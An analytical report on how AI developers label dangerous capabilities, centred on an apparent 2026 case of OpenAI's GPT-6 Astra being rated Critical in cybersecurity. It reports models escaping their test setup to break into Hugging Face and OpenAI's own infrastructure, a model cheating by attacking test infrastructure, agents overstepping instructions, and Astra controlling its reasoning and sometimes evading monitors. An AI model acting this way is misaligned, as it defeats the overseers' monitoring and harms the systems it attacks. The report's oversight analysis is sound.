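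Anthropic's statements about known weapons show how gradual the change can be. In May 2025, it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons as "likely crossed". It also notes that Anthropic's new policy puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold. By September 2026, Anthropic stated plainly that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone make such a weapon. These are different models, so the stronger wording partly reflects stronger abilities. But Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections at the start, so it had no new level to announce when its conclusion became firmer.

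Anthropic still had good reason to apply the ASL-3 protections without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. If it had needed proof, it would have had to release the model with weaker safeguards or delay it while the tests continued. Announcing that the model had reached the threshold would have drawn public attention, but Anthropic itself found the evidence inconclusive. If later tests had shown the model to be harmless, people would have had less reason to believe the next announcement.

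A company could avoid most of the confusion by stating next to a model's label whether it found the capability or could not rule it out. For example, "Protected as High in cybersecurity, because we could not rule it out" is only slightly longer than "High in cybersecurity". The company could also say which test would settle the question and when it expects a result, so that outsiders know when to ask again.

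These questions are easier to settle in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI at first couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, then confirmed it by having the model break into heavily defended software. Researchers can't responsibly run the equivalent test in biology, which would mean giving a novice a model and seeing whether they can build a working weapon. They have to rely on harmless substitutes, and someone can always argue that the real task would have been harder.

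## Whether the capability belongs to the model or to its configuration

To confirm that Astra was Critical, OpenAI gave it source code, debugging tools, web access and many hours of computing time. With less help, Astra might have failed. A model's weights can't attack anything until someone runs them with a set of tools, a computing budget, and safeguards on or off. These make up the model's configuration, and every capability finding depends on at least one configuration.

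Someone who thinks capability belongs to the model can accept that the model needs a suitable configuration to show it. A car's top speed is a fact about the car, even though the car needs fuel and a driver to reach it. Similarly, "the model can do X" can mean that it does X in some realistic configuration. The harder questions are which configurations count as realistic, and what people who use a weaker one can learn from a result obtained with the strongest. These questions have become practical because companies now offer the same model in several configurations.

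### What a test adds to the weights

The same model weights can score very differently depending on how much computing a tester allows. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five attempts and 99% for twenty.

Which of two models is more capable can depend on how much the user is willing to spend. ExploitGym has 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote similar amounts of text while working. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by writing much more.

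Testers also have to choose a safeguard setting, and sometimes they change the weights to get it. A "helpful-only" model is trained differently from the product, so its score doesn't strictly measure the product's weights. Its score also isn't always higher than the product's. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which makes sense for a test meant to find the most a model can do.

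### How OpenAI tested Astra for cyberattacks

OpenAI's finding that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems includes the condition "with the right tools and access". "Access" could mean access to a target's source code or permission to use Astra with fewer safeguards. Astra had both in at least some of the tests.

The main results came from quite different setups.

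| Test | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine | Source code, a description of each flaw, its patch and debugging tools | 100% |
| Newer internal set: 20 serious V8 flaws | Flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff | 31.5% |
| Hardened browser | Source code, research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents | Attack on the official release after 41 hours |
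| Hardened operating system | The same | Full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security firm Irregular | A closed environment without public internet access | 86 of 226 challenges |

Subagents are additional AI agents that a model can give parts of its work to.

OpenAI noted in its September 1 announcement that the Astra benchmark results it showed reflected Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Daybreak is OpenAI's program for vetted cybersecurity defenders, and Daybreak Blue gives them the general model with fewer restrictions. The perfect ExploitBench score is therefore direct evidence about the trusted-access product. It is also evidence about the weights, although Astra may have remembered some of the flaws. It provides almost no evidence about what an ordinary customer can get Astra to do. OpenAI's launch announcement,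 *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same 100% score among Astra's achievements without naming a configuration beside it.

The newer set is better evidence about the weights because Astra couldn't have memorized the answers. Astra scored 31.5% on it, down from 100% on the older set, and GPT-6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's drop doesn't measure memorization alone, because the flaws were different and the two tests appear to be scored differently. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code on the target.

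The tests on the browser and operating system come closest to meeting the Critical definition. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or direct the research. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The request was a small human contribution, but it didn't tell Astra how to get past those protections.

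These results show what the weights can do with a large budget and good tools. A trusted-access customer with similar resources might come close to these results, though OpenAI would be monitoring the work. The default product should block the attempt, because OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chaining to users in its trusted-access program.

Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra found serious zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it didn't break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts chose different targets and gave Astra web access, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a designation can depend on the setup. A company that had only Irregular's results could reasonably have hesitated to call Astra Critical.

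### What vetted users can do that others can't

OpenAI also measured how often Astra completed cybersecurity tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof-of-concept exploit is a small program that shows a flaw is real, and red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
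|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

By default, Astra completed slightly fewer of these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed more. Someone building exploits through the ordinary product would therefore have found Astra, which was rated Critical, slightly less useful than its predecessor.

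Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says this is intentional because the requests go beyond the program's purpose. The Daybreak Blue figures therefore depend on both what the model can do and what it is permitted to do, so the 3.5% can't be used to estimate what the weights could do.

OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts that seem high-risk. In that setting, the model refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defense. Ordinary customers, vetted defenders and suspicious accounts can therefore get very different help from Astra, but OpenAI's capability label is Critical for all of them.

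### Versions for trusted users

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two kinds of access the company offered in response. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level blocks on the general model. Daybreak Red offers separate models with extra cybersecurity training. OpenAI built the first of these to be announced, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by training GPT-5.6 Sol to perform better on specialized tasks and to refuse fewer risky ones.

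Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5, 2026. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training it to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that it was available at first only to a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if malicious users had access to it.

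GPT-6 Cyber has its own system card and designation. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capability as Critical, compared with High for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). A separate designation makes sense because extra training changes the weights, so OpenAI can't assume that Astra's results still apply.

The effect of the extra training is harder to measure. GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol developed them for 166 with the same research software, but that gap reflects both the extra training and the improvement between generations. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, and the general GPT-5.6 Sol scored a maximum of 30.3%. If the two runs were comparable, the general model already had most of the ability.

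Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes the company's trusted-access program, Fairwind, in the part on mitigations, separately from the assessment of the model against Google's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The cybersecurity part contains one CCL assessment and no separate one for Fairwind users. Google thus treats Fairwind more like OpenAI treats Daybreak Blue than like OpenAI treats GPT-6 Cyber.

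Shared weights are better evidence of shared capability than a shared name. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna belong to the same family as Astra and were trained on the same types of data, but OpenAI treats them as High in cybersecurity and determined that both fall below Critical. By contrast, OpenAI's "dots", agents that work continuously with their own cloud computer and browser, run on Astra itself. OpenAI added tests for dots because Astra may behave differently when it runs for a long time. Each test gave a dot an initial task, several related tasks and then a final one. When the number of related tasks in the middle rose from five to ten, the share of runs in which the dot overstepped its instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of these violations was severe, but testing Astra only on single tasks would have missed the increase.

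### Thresholds that depend on use

Some thresholds depend on how a model has been used, not only on its weights. Google's first level for AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. A model that nobody has used this way can't meet the definition, however capable it is, so one of two identical models could reach the level while the other doesn't.

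Google expects such acceleration to come from systems of models built into how researchers work, "rather than the model alone". A thief who took only the weights would lack the surrounding system, which is one reason Google recommends level 3 security instead of the most expensive security.

Google's higher research level depends on cost as well as ability. The model has to fully automate a research team's work at roughly the same total cost as the human team. A model that was too expensive to qualify could reach the level a year later, with no change to its weights, because computing had become cheaper.

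Google can measure how much AI speeds up AI research partly by looking at its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that research than it does. For misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who may work harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Because this finding rests partly on Google's own progress, it reflects the company's research as much as the model.

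A table in Anthropic's current policy has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals on their own and deceive people. Such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this entry to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor. A company could move a model across this threshold in either direction just by changing how much access it has.

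Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also depend on events outside the model. A model meets the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible major cause. It defines doubling as two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

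To count, the new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. More staff or computing power could also speed up progress, so Anthropic has to judge how much of the change comes from automation, which it can't do by testing a single model.

Usage thresholds fit these risks better than a pure test of ability would, since a model that could sabotage a laboratory is much less dangerous without access to one. But while a company can test before release whether a model can write exploits, it can't observe that a model has sped up research until after this has happened. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by also counting a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

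### Open and stolen weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief does, the user chooses the configuration and can leave out most of the safeguards.

The user still has to supply the rest of the configuration. Debuggers and similar tools are easy to get, but running 64 subagents for more than a day takes a lot of computing power. A hobbyist with a stolen copy of Astra might be unable to repeat the browser attack, while a well-funded criminal group might do so easily. The group could also retrain the model for hacking, as OpenAI did to make GPT-6 Cyber, and make it more dangerous than it was when stolen.

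A label based on the default product would be nearly useless for open weights, because users can change the default. Google's framework still allows it to release the weights of a model at a Critical Capability Level, with less security than recommended, if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google would also have to find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, and it could give little credit to safeguards that users can remove. It would probably have to argue that few people were likely to misuse the model, or that they could already do similar things with other public models.

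Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry cover theft of model weights as well as use of a company's products. A developer that follows them must therefore consider at least two configurations, the one it sells and the one a thief would have.

### Which configuration the label should describe

The best argument for labeling a model by its strongest plausible configuration is that a company uses the label to decide how carefully to guard the weights, and someone who stole them wouldn't choose to run the weakest configuration. Configurations also tend to get stronger after release, as OpenAI planned for Astra's cybersecurity functions. OpenAI would have had to revise a label based on the settings at release each time it expanded those functions or someone found a good jailbreak.

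The objection is that ordinary users can't reach that configuration. Someone who hears that Astra is Critical may think anyone with a ChatGPT account can use it to break into a hardened browser. In OpenAI's tests, the default product completed only 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are much easier to produce. The one-word label omits the condition about tools and access, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) included it when explaining the designation.

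A low completion rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.976⁵⁰, or about 70%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again, and OpenAI may restrict an account that keeps asking. But the average completion rate across test requests still doesn't measure a determined attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

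"Plausible" also needs a limit. With a big enough budget and enough expert help, a fairly weak model could contribute to a serious attack, and a label that covered every such case would no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. OpenAI's cybersecurity definition limits human help by requiring the model to work without intervention. It doesn't limit computing power, so Astra's 41 hours with up to 64 subagents counts as much as a break-in that took one agent ten minutes.

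The capability label should be based on the strongest plausible configuration, because a company that underestimates what the weights can do may guard them too lightly. But the company should publish that configuration alongside the label. For Astra, it could say, "Critical in cybersecurity, with source code, web access and up to 64 subagents; the default product completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits." Customers could then see how the product they use is likely to perform, and security staff could see what someone who stole the weights might be able to do. The added detail would also help readers compare Astra with later versions such as GPT-6 Cyber, because Critical is OpenAI's highest level and the label alone can't show whether a later version is more capable.

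## Whether a label permits or forbids release

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it had reached "Critical", so that label does not mean a model is too dangerous to release. "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) also does not mean that someone has checked a model and found it safe. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

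A label can set conditions that a company must meet before it releases a model, or even before it continues training one, but it does not by itself permit or forbid release. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the company could not further develop a model that still scored critical with its safeguards on. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model past one of its thresholds unless the required protections were in place. How much such conditions restrain a company depends on their wording and on who decides whether the company has met them.

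### What High and Critical require

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development. The guidelines for High differ by category.

| High in | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before outside release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls | No specific guideline | Safeguards against misuse |
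| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against misuse |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | No specific guideline | No specific guideline |

A High rating in self-improvement changes little on its own. When OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November, the guidelines for the rating listed only security controls that the model's High rating in biology already required.

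In every category, the guideline for Critical is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives several pages of examples for High but none for Critical, because OpenAI had no Critical model in April 2025. OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard itself, as long as it also has sufficient safeguards in place.

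When the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards, it can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a narrower release. It aims to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve for one year. The framework does not require the board to approve a release beforehand, but the board can reverse one.

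### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It reasons that its safeguards could then do less to reduce the risk to the world. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then announce the change and share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's.

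OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Relaxing safeguards can increase that risk even after a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them, so 5 succeed. A rival then releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop only 60%. If everyone tries the rival's model first, 40 succeed. The other 60 turn to OpenAI's model, where 3 succeed, bringing the total to 43. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 80%, 12 of those 60 would succeed and the total would be 52.

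The same change would have let 15 more people succeed before the rival's release, and now it lets 9 more succeed. OpenAI's safeguards matter less than they did, but nine extra attackers is hard to call negligible. The condition would be easier to meet if most of the people the rival stopped also lacked the skill to get past OpenAI's weaker safeguards.

OpenAI didn't mention any such adjustment in its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra. Rivals can still affect the result, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight that risk carried.

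### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI first applied the Critical rules to Astra. The table shows what changed at each step, with "no change" where OpenAI announced nothing new.

| Date in 2026 | Capability finding | Safeguards | Decisions about training, use and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Critical not ruled out | Stricter requirements for Astra | Some internal work paused, release delayed |
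| August 18 | No change | More detail on the new requirements, which OpenAI had only partly met | Two-week training pause disclosed, largest run still on hold |
| August 28 | No change | New requirements in place for the largest run | Largest run restarted |
| September 1 | Critical reached | Judged sufficient for release | Release planned |
| September 3 | No change | Safeguards in use with the public product | Broad release, with advanced cybersecurity work restricted |

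OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day. It paused internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions during training, testing and other work in which the model could act on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

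On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and gathered more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. Rapid progress in its research had made both more urgent.

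The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. If it flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The run was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it did not settle whether OpenAI could release the existing version.

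Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The safeguards had to address people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions on its own. To test whether Astra would take such actions, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

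The release followed on September 3, with advanced cybersecurity work restricted as planned.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was uncertain whether Astra was Critical, and that uncertainty held up the release. When OpenAI later confirmed that the model was Critical, it also judged that it could go ahead with the release, so the delay was almost over. In this case, the label "Critical" did not mean that the model was too dangerous to release.

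It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the framework committed the company to pausing development at Critical, while Axios says it required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards. The framework's wording is closer to Fortune's account. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and let training and tests continue where they met the new requirements, which is closer to what Axios describes.

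OpenAI has two reasonable defenses. On August 7 it had found only that Astra might be Critical, not that it was. The duty to halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable controls, and it could argue that its August requirements specified them. But its announcements describe particular measures and goals, without a standard for Critical as detailed as the one for High. OpenAI was also still rewriting the framework when it restarted the large run. An outsider therefore can't tell exactly when the duty to halt began or what ended it.

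### Pauses the label didn't cause

The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra designation led to overlapping pauses, but they were separate events. Astra played no part in the break-in, and none of the models that did were designated Critical, because Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that label.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that those models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full cybersecurity risk. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

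| What OpenAI paused | Cause |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Mainly the break-in, with Astra as an added reason |
| Work with Astra that fell below the new security requirements | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | Both, along with a wish for more evidence of alignment |

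OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. In August it cited both events and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come after the break-in and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. Both accounts can be true if the break-in exposed weak containment and Astra made that weakness more dangerous, but they make it hard to attribute the whole pause to the Preparedness Framework.

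The Astra designation had a clearer effect on monitoring. Before August 7, OpenAI's new rules required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Afterward, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The Critical rule is meant for this kind of control, since it applies long before any customer can use the model.

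### The case that the framework worked

A framework like this is supposed to make a company act on an unwelcome test result. OpenAI published such a result within a day, before it was certain. It delayed its most capable model, took on the burden of monitoring, and released the model with its most dangerous uses restricted. Altman presented the August pause as keeping a promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety and alignment.

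Some outside observers at least partly agreed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She argued that pacing AI development requires companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to, but doesn't require a delay of fixed length.

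Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Freedman also suggested that OpenAI paused to keep more of its researchers from leaving. Several leaders of its safety work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

The case is good evidence that a designation can delay a release by a few weeks. But the launch came just 27 days after the first announcement, and in that time OpenAI prepared safeguards it considered sufficient. Nobody has yet seen what OpenAI would do if a finished model needed safeguards that would take a year to build, or that nobody knew how to build.

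### One company in every role

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, decided that Astra had reached it, judged its own safeguards and approved the release. It can also rewrite the rules, and was doing so during the Astra case. A company in that position could approve a model by lowering its standard for safeguards, and still describe the safeguards as "sufficient" in its announcement.

Freedman had doubts about the future and told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them a strong commercial reason not to fall behind.

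There was also a dispute over who did the assessing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, weeks before the Astra decision. OpenAI says the team remains. Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders cannot easily check how many people examined Astra's safeguards or how free they were to object.

The judgment about safeguards needed careful examination because OpenAI relied partly on monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it reported at launch that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what that reasoning revealed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

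OpenAI responded to this concern with test results. Its testers told Astra to attack a decoy. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning missed more of the attacks when Astra knew about it, but another that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to break rules. These are good reasons to think the safeguards might be sufficient, but the decoy attacks were unusually blatant, and Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on a different set of sabotage tasks.

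The institute might have helped settle the matter, but it had too little time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra carries out long tasks. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable in all settings.

OpenAI's process has some checks. Two outside organizations, Irregular and SecureBio, tested Astra, and any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework. But the outside tests mostly concern what the model can do and how well particular safeguards work. The release depended on a judgment that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient, and no outside body has to agree with that judgment.

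### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic's original rule came closer to making a label forbid something. Williams and Freund recount that the company had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the matching protections were ready, Anthropic would have to pause. A crossed threshold therefore blocked the model only until the protections were in place, as it does at OpenAI.

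The promise always had an exception. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. The second version broadened the exception considerably: Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in making the case for government regulation.

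That exception was looser than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic could act before the other developer had reached the threshold. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to separate the protections it plans to apply whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. The policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause whenever it can't keep risk acceptably low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, called this the biggest change.

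Anthropic also changed its starting point for future protections. Previously, it began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it begins with a lower standard and will go higher if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Both rules could lead to the same protections, but Anthropic no longer has to justify doing less than the high standard.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every company at the frontier. If it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do frontier safety research and influence other companies. Suppose two companies each have a dangerous model. If one stops offering its model and its customers move to the other, a dangerous model is still in wide use, and the company that cared more about safety has less money and influence. This argument is weaker if a pause would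 persuade a government to act or embarrass the competitor into pausing too.

Anthropic had hoped for that kind of effect when it wrote the first policy. It expected that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, people would recognize the danger and governments would help coordinate a response. By 2026, it had concluded that governments were acting slowly and that political attention had shifted to competitiveness and economic growth. Its inconclusive tests had also weakened its case for others to act.

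Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure, through its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists goals that the company will grade publicly, though it says they are not "hard commitments". Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are clearly more effective and it can do so at a similar cost.

### Objections to dropping the pause

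Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice that signaled the danger was serious. A long report in which the company admits that the risk is too high and explains why it released the model anyway won't get the same reaction.

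They also worry that other developers, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitment without the extra disclosure. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should be pushing for it harder than it has. It could also have made commitments that don't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

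Despite this, they prefer the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they see less of a loss than other critics do.

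Nobody can now test whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. If it would have, the company gave up a real restraint; otherwise, it mostly gave up the appearance of one. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

### The two companies change places

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have switched positions. OpenAI, which critics had often considered the less cautious of the two, had announced a two-week pause in some of its work. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to Axios, Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safe scaling hadn't changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause.

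The difference in conduct doesn't show which company's models were safer. OpenAI had just found serious weaknesses in its containment and had a model that might be Critical under its own rules. Anthropic no longer had a rule that tied a threshold to a pause, so it could answer the question with an argument about its safeguards. That argument may have been correct, but Anthropic judged it itself.

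OpenAI has since argued similarly that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to ai-today.org's summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it says that decision put it at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is a set of thresholds for every leading developer. At each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. This would restore much of what Anthropic's old promise was meant to do, but a company that stopped at a threshold would know its rivals had to stop there too. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, one of the few areas where it found Astra worse than its predecessor. It has not yet proposed where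 to set that threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

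## How mixed-up labels distort public and policy claims

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds would work only if every developer meant the same thing by "reaching" a threshold. Currently, a label can change meaning from one paragraph of a news story to the next. A few examples from 2024 to 2026 can show how this happens, though not how often. Several writers reported the same facts correctly.

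### What writers made of the labels

Some writers described a capability as a risk. On September 1, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) opened by correctly describing Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity capability threshold. A few paragraphs later, it said that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk" and that this is "the first time any model has posed such a risk".

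OpenAI's announcement that day supports only the opening. OpenAI reported a capability and separately concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, so the later sentence nearly reverses its view of the risk. OpenAI also wrote that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level, and made no claim about other companies' models.

ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team, put Astra at "the highest cybersecurity risk level, Critical" on September 4. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* calls Critical a "threat level" and says OpenAI went ahead despite "unprecedented security risks". Its headline makes the opposite mistake by presenting OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards as fact.

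OpenAI is partly responsible for this vocabulary. Its 2023 framework scored models by risk, and its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, uses "risk tiers" for descriptions of what a model can do. A reporter who called Critical a risk tier would be following OpenAI's usage.

Other writers treat a label as a verdict on whether a model should be released. The headline of Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026), which TechRadar published on September 4, continues "releases it anyway". "Anyway" implies that the finding was a reason to withhold the model, but under OpenAI's framework it was a reason to put stronger safeguards in place before release. A critic who thinks those safeguards are too weak could fairly write "anyway" if they made that objection clear to readers.

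Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* presents a risk warning as an achievement. It credits GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of Sam Altman's February 5, 2026 post, with an "elevated status in cyber defense capabilities". But the High threshold concerns help with attacks, and it applies to the model, not the company. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it. A business choosing a supplier could mistake this label for a security certificate.

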